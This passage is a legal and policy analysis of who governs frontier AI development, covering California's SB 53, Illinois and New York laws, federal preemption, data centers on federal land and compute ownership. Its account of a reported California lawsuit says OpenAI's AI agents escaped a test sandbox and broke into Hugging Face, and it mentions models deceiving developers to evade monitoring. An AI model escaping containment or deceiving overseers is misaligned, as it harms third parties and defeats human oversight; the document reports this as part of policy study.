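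The framework comes closest to governing development, because a large developer must do what its framework promises, but the developer chooses what to promise. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must address, such as the use of outside testers and decisions to use a model widely inside the company, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Alder could weaken its framework at any time, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

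The summaries that SB 53 requires on risk from internal use cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers. New York City's proposed rule would not cover those models because it applies to sales and deployment. Companies send the summaries confidentially to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 gives that office no power to make Alder stop using the model.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

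The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If Alder took in $10 billion a year, $1 million would be less than an hour's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. Safety employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own lawsuits.

### What section 5(f) takes from cities

Section 5(f) of SB 53 voids any local law adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in how they manage catastrophic risk. That cutoff falls almost nine months before the governor signed the bill, so a city could not avoid preemption by passing a rule while the legislature was still debating.

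San Francisco therefore can't license training runs above 10^26 operations or make Alder test whether its models can help build a biological weapon. It also can't pass an ordinance demanding copies of the incident reports that Alder sends to the state. A California county couldn't limit frontier training through its zoning code either.

Section 5(f) blocks a local law only if the law is specifically about frontier developers and deals with catastrophic risk. Zoning, building codes, noise limits, general business taxes and minimum wage laws survive because they apply to many kinds of company. A moratorium on all large data centers survives for the same reason, even if some of its supporters are worried about superintelligence. A rule aimed at frontier developers can also survive if it deals with something other than catastrophic risk, such as how chatbots treat children. Some law-firm summaries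 overstate section 5(f), as if it ended all local regulation of frontier AI.

A harder case would be a San Francisco rule requiring every company that tests hacking tools to keep its tests off the public internet. The rule would cover ordinary security firms as well as labs. Alder would argue that the city was really regulating catastrophic risk, and that the state had taken over that subject even where section 5(f) doesn't apply. The city could reply that the legislature chose the word "specifically" and that a court should give it some effect. The city has the better argument on the wording, but it could still lose, because courts can also find implied preemption.

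A city's agreement with a developer is probably safe from state preemption, since a contract isn't a law that the city has adopted. An ordinance requiring safety terms in every contract with a frontier developer would be more likely to be preempted.

SB 53 also leaves cities poorly informed. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a San Francisco supervisor can't get them with a records request. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list cities. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that anonymizes and combines the incidents. A city's police or fire department might be warned within 24 hours if it were the appropriate authority for an emergency.

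The legislature justified secrecy by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for an unfixed security hole, but much less so for an incident that ended a year ago. Cambridge had its laboratories report unusual illnesses directly to the city.

### Illinois and New York

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws use California's two thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

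| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | Every year | No |
| Statement on file to develop or deploy in the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
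| Local rules | Void if specifically about frontier developers' catastrophic risk | Only the state may regulate frontier models | No clause |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

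California's SB 53 already requires anonymous internal reporting for employees, with monthly updates, in nearly the same words as the Illinois law. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also presents this requirement as an Illinois addition to California's approach.

Illinois and New York require a statement listing a company's owners, offices and contacts. The statement is more like San Francisco's business registration than a license, because neither state's law lets officials reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

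Illinois restricts cities more than California does. Section 35 makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", whether or not a rule concerns catastrophic risk. A Chicago ordinance on how frontier models treat children could therefore be preempted, while a similar one in San Francisco might survive. The legislature didn't need the three-fifths majority that Illinois requires for some preemption, because a simple majority can reserve a power that the state itself exercises. A simple majority can't reserve the power to tax in this way, so Chicago can still tax AI companies. It can also zone data centers, because zoning regulates land use rather than models.

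The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, would also have stopped home-rule cities from regulating disclosures about AI in businesses' communications with consumers. The final law omits that provision, so Chicago could still try to make shops tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

New York's law has no such clause. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, doesn't mention cities or local law, and its duties are in addition to any under "other law". New York City can therefore keep working on its own bills, including Intro 2602, which provides for outside validators.

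A company could still argue that state law implicitly preempts Intro 2602, because the bill would forbid deploying models that state law allows. New York's courts have not always accepted this kind of argument. In *Jancyn Manufacturing Corp. v. County of Suffolk* (1987), the state's highest court upheld a county law that banned certain cesspool additives unless a county official approved them, even though state law also regulated them. But Suffolk was protecting its own groundwater, and New York City would have to explain how a model trained in Ohio poses a local danger.

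The city has safer options. It could require developers to tell it about incidents that harm New Yorkers, or refuse to buy AI systems that no outsider has tested. It could also ask for incident reports from the office that will run the RAISE Act, which may share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a city. Intro 2600, which would let people sue over inadequate safeguards, also has a reasonable chance of holding up in court. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over violations of the act itself, but it doesn't forbid a city from creating one for something else. The state legislature could rule out all these options by copying Illinois's section 35.

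### The "right to compute"

SB 315 takes a power from cities and gives it to the state, while another group of bills would restrict both state and local governments. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, the first of its kind, allows a government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, promotes a similar text, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have introduced their own versions. Ohio's version, House Bill 392, went before the 2025–2026 legislature, which has also been receiving complaints about data centers.

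These bills would reverse the burden of proof that helped Cambridge ban nerve agent research. Under a law like Montana's, the city would have to prove that its ban was needed and that no milder rule would be enough.

Montana's law treats preventing data center nuisances as a compelling interest, so a county could defend a limit on generator noise. A ban on every data center above 25 megawatts would be much harder to defend, since quieter equipment might solve the same problem. A local ban on frontier training would be harder still to justify. If Alder could do the same training in the next state, the ban would hardly reduce the danger to residents, and a judge might well ask why it was necessary. In the Cambridge case, the option of doing the research elsewhere helped the city.

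### Companies based elsewhere

The three state laws apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. New York's applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If Alder moved all its staff to Texas but kept selling to New Yorkers, it would still have to publish a framework describing how its staff in Texas assessed its models.

Companies used to argue that a state could not control business beyond its borders in this way. The US Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their pens or give up a very large market. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid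 because it has practical effects elsewhere. The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four.

Frontier developers can still reply that the pork rule applied to meat sold in California, whereas some AI duties apply to models that nobody sells. This distinction matters little for California when labs use such models in San Francisco. Illinois would find it harder to justify demanding a report on a model that Alder used only in its San Francisco office. A court could avoid the problem by reading the Illinois law to cover only models with some connection to the state. Labs also create such connections when they expand into more states. If Anthropic's staff in Manhattan work on an unreleased model, that model is partly in development in New York.

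A company can also argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. The Court left this test in place in *Ross*, and five justices thought that the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. Frazier and Langrée's objection that rules on training always regulate interstate commerce fits this test best. The present laws are light enough to survive it, since SB 53 mostly requires documents that the major labs were already publishing. A state that made developers retrain their models would have a larger burden to justify.

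State rules so far don't contradict one another, though fifty states could each write different ones. If a single incident triggered all three laws, Alder would have to meet the strictest deadline by reporting to Illinois and New York within 72 hours, and could then send the same facts to California with more than a week to spare. The laws would conflict only if one state required something that another forbade.

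The democratic objection is harder to dismiss. Justice Kavanaugh warned in *Ross* that states with big markets could in effect force their policies on other states, whose residents have no vote in the matter. Justice Gorsuch answered for the Court that companies that choose to sell in a state normally have to follow its laws. That answer works well for a pork producer, which can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else. A lab that trains one model for the whole world is less able to make a separate product for one state.

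### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off, when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. The main reason is that the attack killed or injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. KQED overstates the law's exclusion for evaluations when it says the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking.

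California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither is specific to AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under control. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

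Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

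If Bonta wins, California will have more control over development than SB 53 gives it. A judge could tell OpenAI how to contain its experiments, whereas SB 53 only makes the company follow a plan it wrote itself. SB 53 leaves room for such a lawsuit because it doesn't limit remedies under existing law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and judges differ on how far public nuisance extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the trial court had stretched the doctrine too far.

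A state can sue an AI lab based elsewhere. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as being about deceptive practices and harm to Floridians, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of states, including the offices of the Iowa Attorney General and the Alabama Attorney General (2026), demanded information from OpenAI, and Alabama then subpoenaed the company in August.

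California has some advantages as the host state. OpenAI's main offices are there, so the state's courts can hear almost any claim against it. Florida, by contrast, must connect its claims to what OpenAI did in Florida or to Floridians. Many of the engineers who ran the tests probably also live where a California court can order them to testify.

San Francisco could have tried much the same suit itself. State law lets its city attorney sue under the Unfair Competition Law and over public nuisances in the city. Section 5(f) doesn't prevent such suits, because it voids local laws and the suits would rest on state law. Ten California cities and counties, including San Francisco, sued lead paint makers for public nuisance and settled for $305 million in 2019.

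But that case took 19 years, and the paint was on the walls of local homes. San Francisco would have to show that OpenAI's testing endangered people in the city. It could argue that the company runs its experiments from there and that local hospitals and utilities use the same internet as everyone else. A judge might think that every city in the world faces the same danger, but such a suit is probably San Francisco's best remaining way to challenge how a lab develops its models.

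### Is a state of 39 million people a local democracy?

San Francisco has about 2 percent of California's population and elects one of the state's 40 senators. Its senator at the time, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, so the city had influence over the law far out of proportion to its population. It can't count on having that much influence over future laws. If 80 percent of San Franciscans wanted stricter rules on catastrophic risk than SB 53 contains, they would have to persuade the rest of California.

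There are good reasons to make these rules at the state level. A lab can leave San Francisco much more easily than California, and even if it left the state, it would have to comply if it kept doing business there. The state can also afford to sue OpenAI. California has more than 480 cities, few of which could evaluate a safety framework.

Residents lose any direct part in the process, because SB 53 has nothing like Cambridge's citizen review board. Each State Assembly member represents nearly half a million people, and voters can't easily tell whether the law is working because the incident reports are secret.

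SB 53 shows that a government below the national level can put conditions on frontier developers. It is democratic control by a host region, but it is a poor example of *local* control because it bars the people who live closest to the labs from setting stricter safety conditions through their city governments. The state's size doesn't give it much more right than a city has to decide for everyone else, since Californians are about half of one percent of the people a catastrophe could affect.

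## Can national governments take AI development out of local hands?

The US government could override most local rules on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 it had overridden very few. Congress can pass a law that overrides them. Federal agencies can offer developers land or contracts that local law only partly governs. The government can also try to control a developer or its compute directly. Private companies still own most frontier compute, and they have built their largest American campuses on private land, where they need local permits.

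### Preemption by Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and their political subdivisions, including cities and counties, from enforcing laws on AI models or systems for ten years. Supporters later renamed this moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, as Bullock recounts in *AI Federalism* (2025). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill later that year also failed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

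Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that the moratorium would have displaced a huge range of state law and put nothing in its place. He thinks frontier development should ideally be mainly a federal matter, but he thinks Congress should preempt only the kinds of state law that its own rules replace. He cites electricity as one precedent. Towns regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale trade under a federal agency in 1935. State and local governments still make many decisions about it, such as how deep to bury power lines.

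A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump's executive order of December 11, instead directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also directed two presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was not to preempt state laws on data center infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

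The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order breaks the administration's promise to exempt data center laws. The wording gives this claim some support. The exemption covers only the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a data center law that it regarded as an AI law. A "permitting reform" could also limit what a county may refuse. However, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray expects the administration's likely legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court.

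The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, "because it is an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them keep the zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes. If Congress agreed, the Ohio county could still turn away Alder's data center, but California could no longer require Alder to write a safety framework.

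The most detailed proposal came in June from two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their Great American AI Act would preempt state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. It would not preempt general laws, common-law claims or laws on how people use or deploy AI. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

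In return, large developers would have duties much like those under California, New York and Illinois law, with fines of up to $1 million a day. They would also have to pay federally licensed organizations to audit them twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The auditors would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, an assessment no state law now requires. State attorneys general could request the audit reports and bring some lawsuits, but DLA Piper's summary lists no similar rights for cities.

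Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. That fairly describes the draft's effect on rules about development, but a city could still regulate the use of AI.

For Alder, much would depend on the draft's definition of development, "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". A San Francisco rule that made Alder test models before release would be void, and so would a condition in the Ohio county's zoning permit that limited training runs. A New York rule about models on sale there would be more likely to survive, though Alder could argue that a check before sale is a rule about development. Trenton's 25-megawatt cap should survive because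 it applies to every kind of data center. A ban on "AI data centers" alone would be more vulnerable, since building one is also something a developer does before deployment.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, that would also set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Nobody had published the draft by mid-September. Under such a law, a San Francisco voter would lose some of her influence through her state, but her national government would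 gain the power to stop a release, which neither her city nor California has under their current AI laws.

House plans in November would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto threat will favor a light-touch law.

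Even if a federal law left stronger state laws in place, SB 53 would still preempt San Francisco's own rules on catastrophic risk. New York City would be in a better position. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a small town to regulate pesticides even though the federal statute mentioned only the authority of states, reasoning that a state may pass its authority on to its towns.

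| Proposal | Local rules on model development | Local decisions on data center sites | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Void for ten years | Probably safe if they covered all data centers | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No direct effect | Left out of the proposed bill, apart from permitting reforms | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Would stop states regulating development | State zoning laws kept | Recommendation to Congress |
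| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Void for three years | Safe if they apply generally | Discussion draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state laws; local effect unclear | Unclear | Not enacted |
| House plans, November 2026 | Would keep stronger state laws | Unclear | Not enacted |

None of the proposals whose terms are public would take ordinary zoning decisions away from towns and counties. Congress could go further. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) points to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limits local zoning of cell towers. A town still decides where towers go, but it can't use zoning to keep wireless service out altogether. It must give written reasons for a refusal, supported by substantial evidence, and it can't refuse a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers would let the Ohio county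 keep Alder away from a school but would probably end outright bans.

### Data centers on federal land

The federal government can offer a developer a site without a new law from Congress. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the courts have held that states and cities can't regulate or tax the United States itself without its consent. The Navy can therefore put up its own building without a city permit. Congress has consented to local control on some subjects, notably air pollution, so the diesel generators on a base may still need a permit from state or regional officials.

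This immunity can extend to a contractor. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court treated a federally owned uranium plant as protected from direct state regulation even though a private company ran it. But the Court found that Congress had allowed the state rule in dispute. If the Energy Department owned a data center and hired Alder to run it for government research, the county would have very little say over the site.

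The question is harder when a private tenant uses federal land for its own business. In the early 1980s, the Granite Rock company was mining limestone in a national forest at Big Sur, on the California coast. The Forest Service had approved its plans, but the California Coastal Commission told it to get a state permit as well. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the commission. Justice O'Connor assumed that federal law prevented California from deciding what the land was used for, but held that the state could require the mine to limit its damage to the environment.

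If Alder leased part of a military base, a state noise limit on its generators would look like an environmental rule, and a ban on data centers would look like a decision about how the land is used. Trenton's power cap would fall between them. *Granite Rock* also rested on the statutes and regulations for national forests, so a court might allow less state control on a base, particularly if the data center did defense work. On some bases, the state long ago ceded its authority to the federal government, and state and local laws passed since then generally don't apply, even to private tenants. A city attorney would have to look up how the government acquired each piece of land.

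Federal agencies have been looking for AI data center developers as tenants. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force offered developers land at five bases. Several of these places are large and remote, with a long history of nuclear work and neighbors who depend on it for jobs, so the federal government may seldom need its immunity from local regulation there.

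San Diego is a much less convenient place to use it. The Navy wants to redevelop NAVWAR, a 70-acre campus in the city's Midway District named after the command that occupies it. Elmer (2026) found in public records that Doug Manchester's development firm had discussed a 400-megawatt data center there with local energy utilities, on land where earlier plans called for housing (*Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site*). Local lawmakers objected (Bowen, 2026, *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus*). The developers then promised that housing would be a "major part" of the project but did not rule out a data center (Elmer, 2026, *Manchester Group Promises Housing Will Be ‘Major Part’ of NAVWAR Development*).

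At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 chip, 400 megawatts could run about 285,000 chips. They would reach the 10^26 threshold in about ten days, on the assumptions used earlier for Trenton. The site could therefore host frontier training in the middle of a large city.

San Diego Mayor Todd Gloria proposed a temporary ban on large data centers, which the city council expected to approve on October 27, according to Voice of San Diego's *Trump Wants Data Centers on Military Land* (2026). But *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) reports that City Hall would be "near powerless" to stop a data center on the Navy's land. This is probably true of zoning while the Navy owns the site. If the Navy sold it to the developer, the city's ordinary powers would normally return, so whether the ban applies depends as much on the terms of the deal as on the ban's wording.

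The developer would still depend on others for several things it can't get from the Navy:

- **Water and sewers.** The city runs both systems. It could insist that a new customer pay for bigger pipes, though a refusal aimed only at federal land would invite a lawsuit for discriminating against the United States. The developer could also do what Project Blue did in Tucson and switch to air cooling.
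- **Electricity.** A private utility supplies San Diego under state regulation, so the decision on a grid connection would mostly lie with the utility and the state. New cables would probably have to run under city streets.
- **Roads.** Construction traffic would have to cross the city, which can set weight limits and charge for damage as long as it treats other builders the same way.
- **Taxes.** In *United States v. City of Detroit* (1958), the Supreme Court let a city tax a private company for its use of a federal factory. San Diego's local governments could probably tax the developer's lease, though not the Navy's ownership.

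These are good grounds for asking for money and design changes, but weak grounds for keeping the data center out, especially if the developer brings its own power and uses little water.

Congress can also give a city the power that federal ownership takes away. Representative Sara Jacobs has proposed a bill that would require local approval of any data center on the Navy's property (Elmer, 2026, *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center*). If it passed, San Diego would have a clearer veto over this federal site than Trenton has over the private project it has already approved. San Diego's residents can't pass the bill themselves, so for now their control over these 70 acres of the city depends on Congress, most of whose members represent other places.

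### Federal contracts and safety rules

A federal contract can also limit a state's rules on frontier models. California's SB 53 excuses a frontier developer from any duty that "strictly conflicts" with what the developer has agreed in a contract with a federal body. The state's legislature chose to give federal contracts this effect, which the Massachusetts court had refused to do in the Cambridge nerve agent case.

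The word "strictly" keeps the exception narrow. Suppose Alder trained a classified model for the Defense Department under a contract that barred it from disclosing anything about the model's abilities. Alder could not both obey the contract and publish the report SB 53 requires, so it could skip the report. It would still have to protect employees who reported dangers in its commercial models and follow its safety framework everywhere else. A contract with no terms on disclosure would create no conflict.

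The exception is risky because the company and its customer write the contract together. If Alder would rather not tell California about certain incidents, it has a reason to accept a broad secrecy clause, and the agency has no particular reason to resist one. State officials might not learn that the clause existed. The legislature could limit the exception to work that the federal government has classified, which would cover the most sensitive contracts without letting Alder negotiate its way out of reporting other incidents.

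### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government has also used its position as a customer to pressure a frontier developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger defense systems.

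Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

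In the dispute, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from defense work and frighten other contractors away from it, which is far more pressure than San Francisco could apply by canceling its own software licenses. But the designation gave the government no ownership of Claude and no authority over what Anthropic trained next. The company went on developing and selling frontier models, and in November it sold shares to the public. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence that Washington already controls the labs than is sometimes assumed.

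The president could also use a stronger power, the Defense Production Act, to require companies to put certain defense orders ahead of other work. A valid order to Alder would override any conflicting city rule. Taking over the company would be much harder. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Congress could authorize the seizure of an AI lab but has not.

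A city's conditions on AI labs are legally safer when they interfere less with federal work. If San Francisco forbade labs based there to supply models for military surveillance, it would be trying to change how the armed forces operate, and a court could strike down the rule as a federal judge struck down Oakland's nuclear-free ordinance. A rule on how Alder's laboratory handles hazardous viruses would interfere far less with any federal contract.

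### Ministers, cities and rulers abroad

English councils have less protection than American cities because a minister can decide a planning case without new legislation. When a council refuses permission, the developer can appeal to a national inspectorate, and the minister can take over the appeal. Ministers have used this power to approve data centers at Iver, a village just west of London, after Buckinghamshire Council turned them down.

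In one of these cases, Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved a 90-megawatt data center in July 2025. The site was a former landfill in the green belt, the protected land around London. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan went to court, arguing that the government should have required a full environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a mistake and that the court should quash the permission.

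The challenge did not restore the council's power. When a court quashes a decision like this one, the case normally goes back to the minister, who can approve the same project again after doing the assessment properly. Residents can gain months of delay and better information about the site's energy use, but they can't make their council's refusal final. The government has since let developers of large data centers apply for approval through the national regime for major infrastructure, in which the council is consulted but does not decide.

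Chinese cities can do a great deal to speed up a local AI lab, but they have little freedom to restrain one that the central government wants to succeed. Hangzhou and other cities compete to offer AI companies money, offices and subsidized computing, and provinces with cheap electricity try to attract data centers. The central government sets the limits. Since 2022 it has directed large data centers toward eight regional hubs, many of them in the west, where power is plentiful. In 2025 it told data centers that receive state money to use Chinese chips, regardless of what the local governments funding them preferred. National rules also require developers to register chatbots they offer to the public, though provincial officials do much of the first review.

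The Gulf states have gone furthest in putting public money into AI infrastructure. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, is building a campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in its first large section. In Saudi Arabia, the national wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. Neither company needs approval from an elected town council to build.

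Abu Dhabi complicates both sides of the argument about local control because it shows that a host region can have firm control of AI infrastructure while its residents have none. It is one of seven emirates in a federation, so in constitutional terms it is a host region. It has more power over its data centers than any American county, but it is governed by a ruler instead of a legislature elected by its residents.

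Gulf rulers also depend on the United States, which requires an export license for advanced American chips sent to the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The United States can attach security conditions to these licenses, so the country that owns a data center does not have sole control over the computers inside it.

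### Who controls a data center outside the United States?

Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens in its territory and over its own companies when they act abroad, so a data center in Spain with an American operator is open to legal claims from both countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They collected public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded the nationality of the company that ran each one or provided its cloud services.

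| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies ran a fairly small share of the projects by number but nearly half by value. Among projects that sources described as having AI uses, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Governments often pay for local data centers to reduce their dependence on foreign powers. If they hire an American company to run the site, they get the building and the jobs but may not become less dependent.

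These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, before most of the Gulf projects, and include plans as well as finished buildings. Richardson and colleagues began by asking an AI search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed schemes than a random sample would have. They also used investment as a stand-in for computing power. The largest gap in the data is that projects making up 36 percent of the value have no known operator. The American share would stay at 48 percent if none of those projects had an American operator and rise to 84 percent if all of them did.

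A legal claim is also weaker than control, as the paper points out. Whether the US government could make an operator in Spain cut off a customer would depend on the company's cooperation, Spanish law and any agreement between the two countries. The Spanish town where the data center stands would have even less influence over its use. The town may have approved the building, but it is unlikely to be consulted about who rents the chips.

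### How much frontier compute do governments own?

The third premise of the case against local control is that national governments control much of the compute or protect it from local interference. If "control" means ownership, the premise is wrong for the United States, where private companies own the five largest campuses that Epoch AI tracks.

The US government owns some very powerful computers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100 at the calculations used to train AI. That makes it about 3 percent as powerful as Colossus 2 in Memphis. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much bigger system at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but still only about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing power.

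Ownership of AI computing power has been shifting toward private companies worldwide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its data set rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The data set misses many machines, particularly in China, where state and private projects can be hard to tell apart. But nothing in the data suggests that governments own most of the computing power used for frontier AI.

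National governments give private compute a lot of help without owning it. They may approve sites, as English ministers did at Iver, lend money and land, or decide where American chips can go. Each kind of help gives them some influence over a developer, but most of it doesn't change a county's zoning powers. Even with a federal research grant, an export license and a letter of support from the president, Alder would still need a rezoning for its Ohio site.

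The second half of the premise, about protection from local interference, works better as a warning about the future than as a description of the present. Congress can limit local refusals, and federal agencies can offer land. So far they have used these powers sparingly, partly because developers have usually found willing counties. If moratoria spread until private sites became scarce, a lease on a military base would be worth much more to a company like Alder. People living near the base would then have less say over the data center than Saline Township had over its own, and they might not get $14 million for giving way, as the township did.
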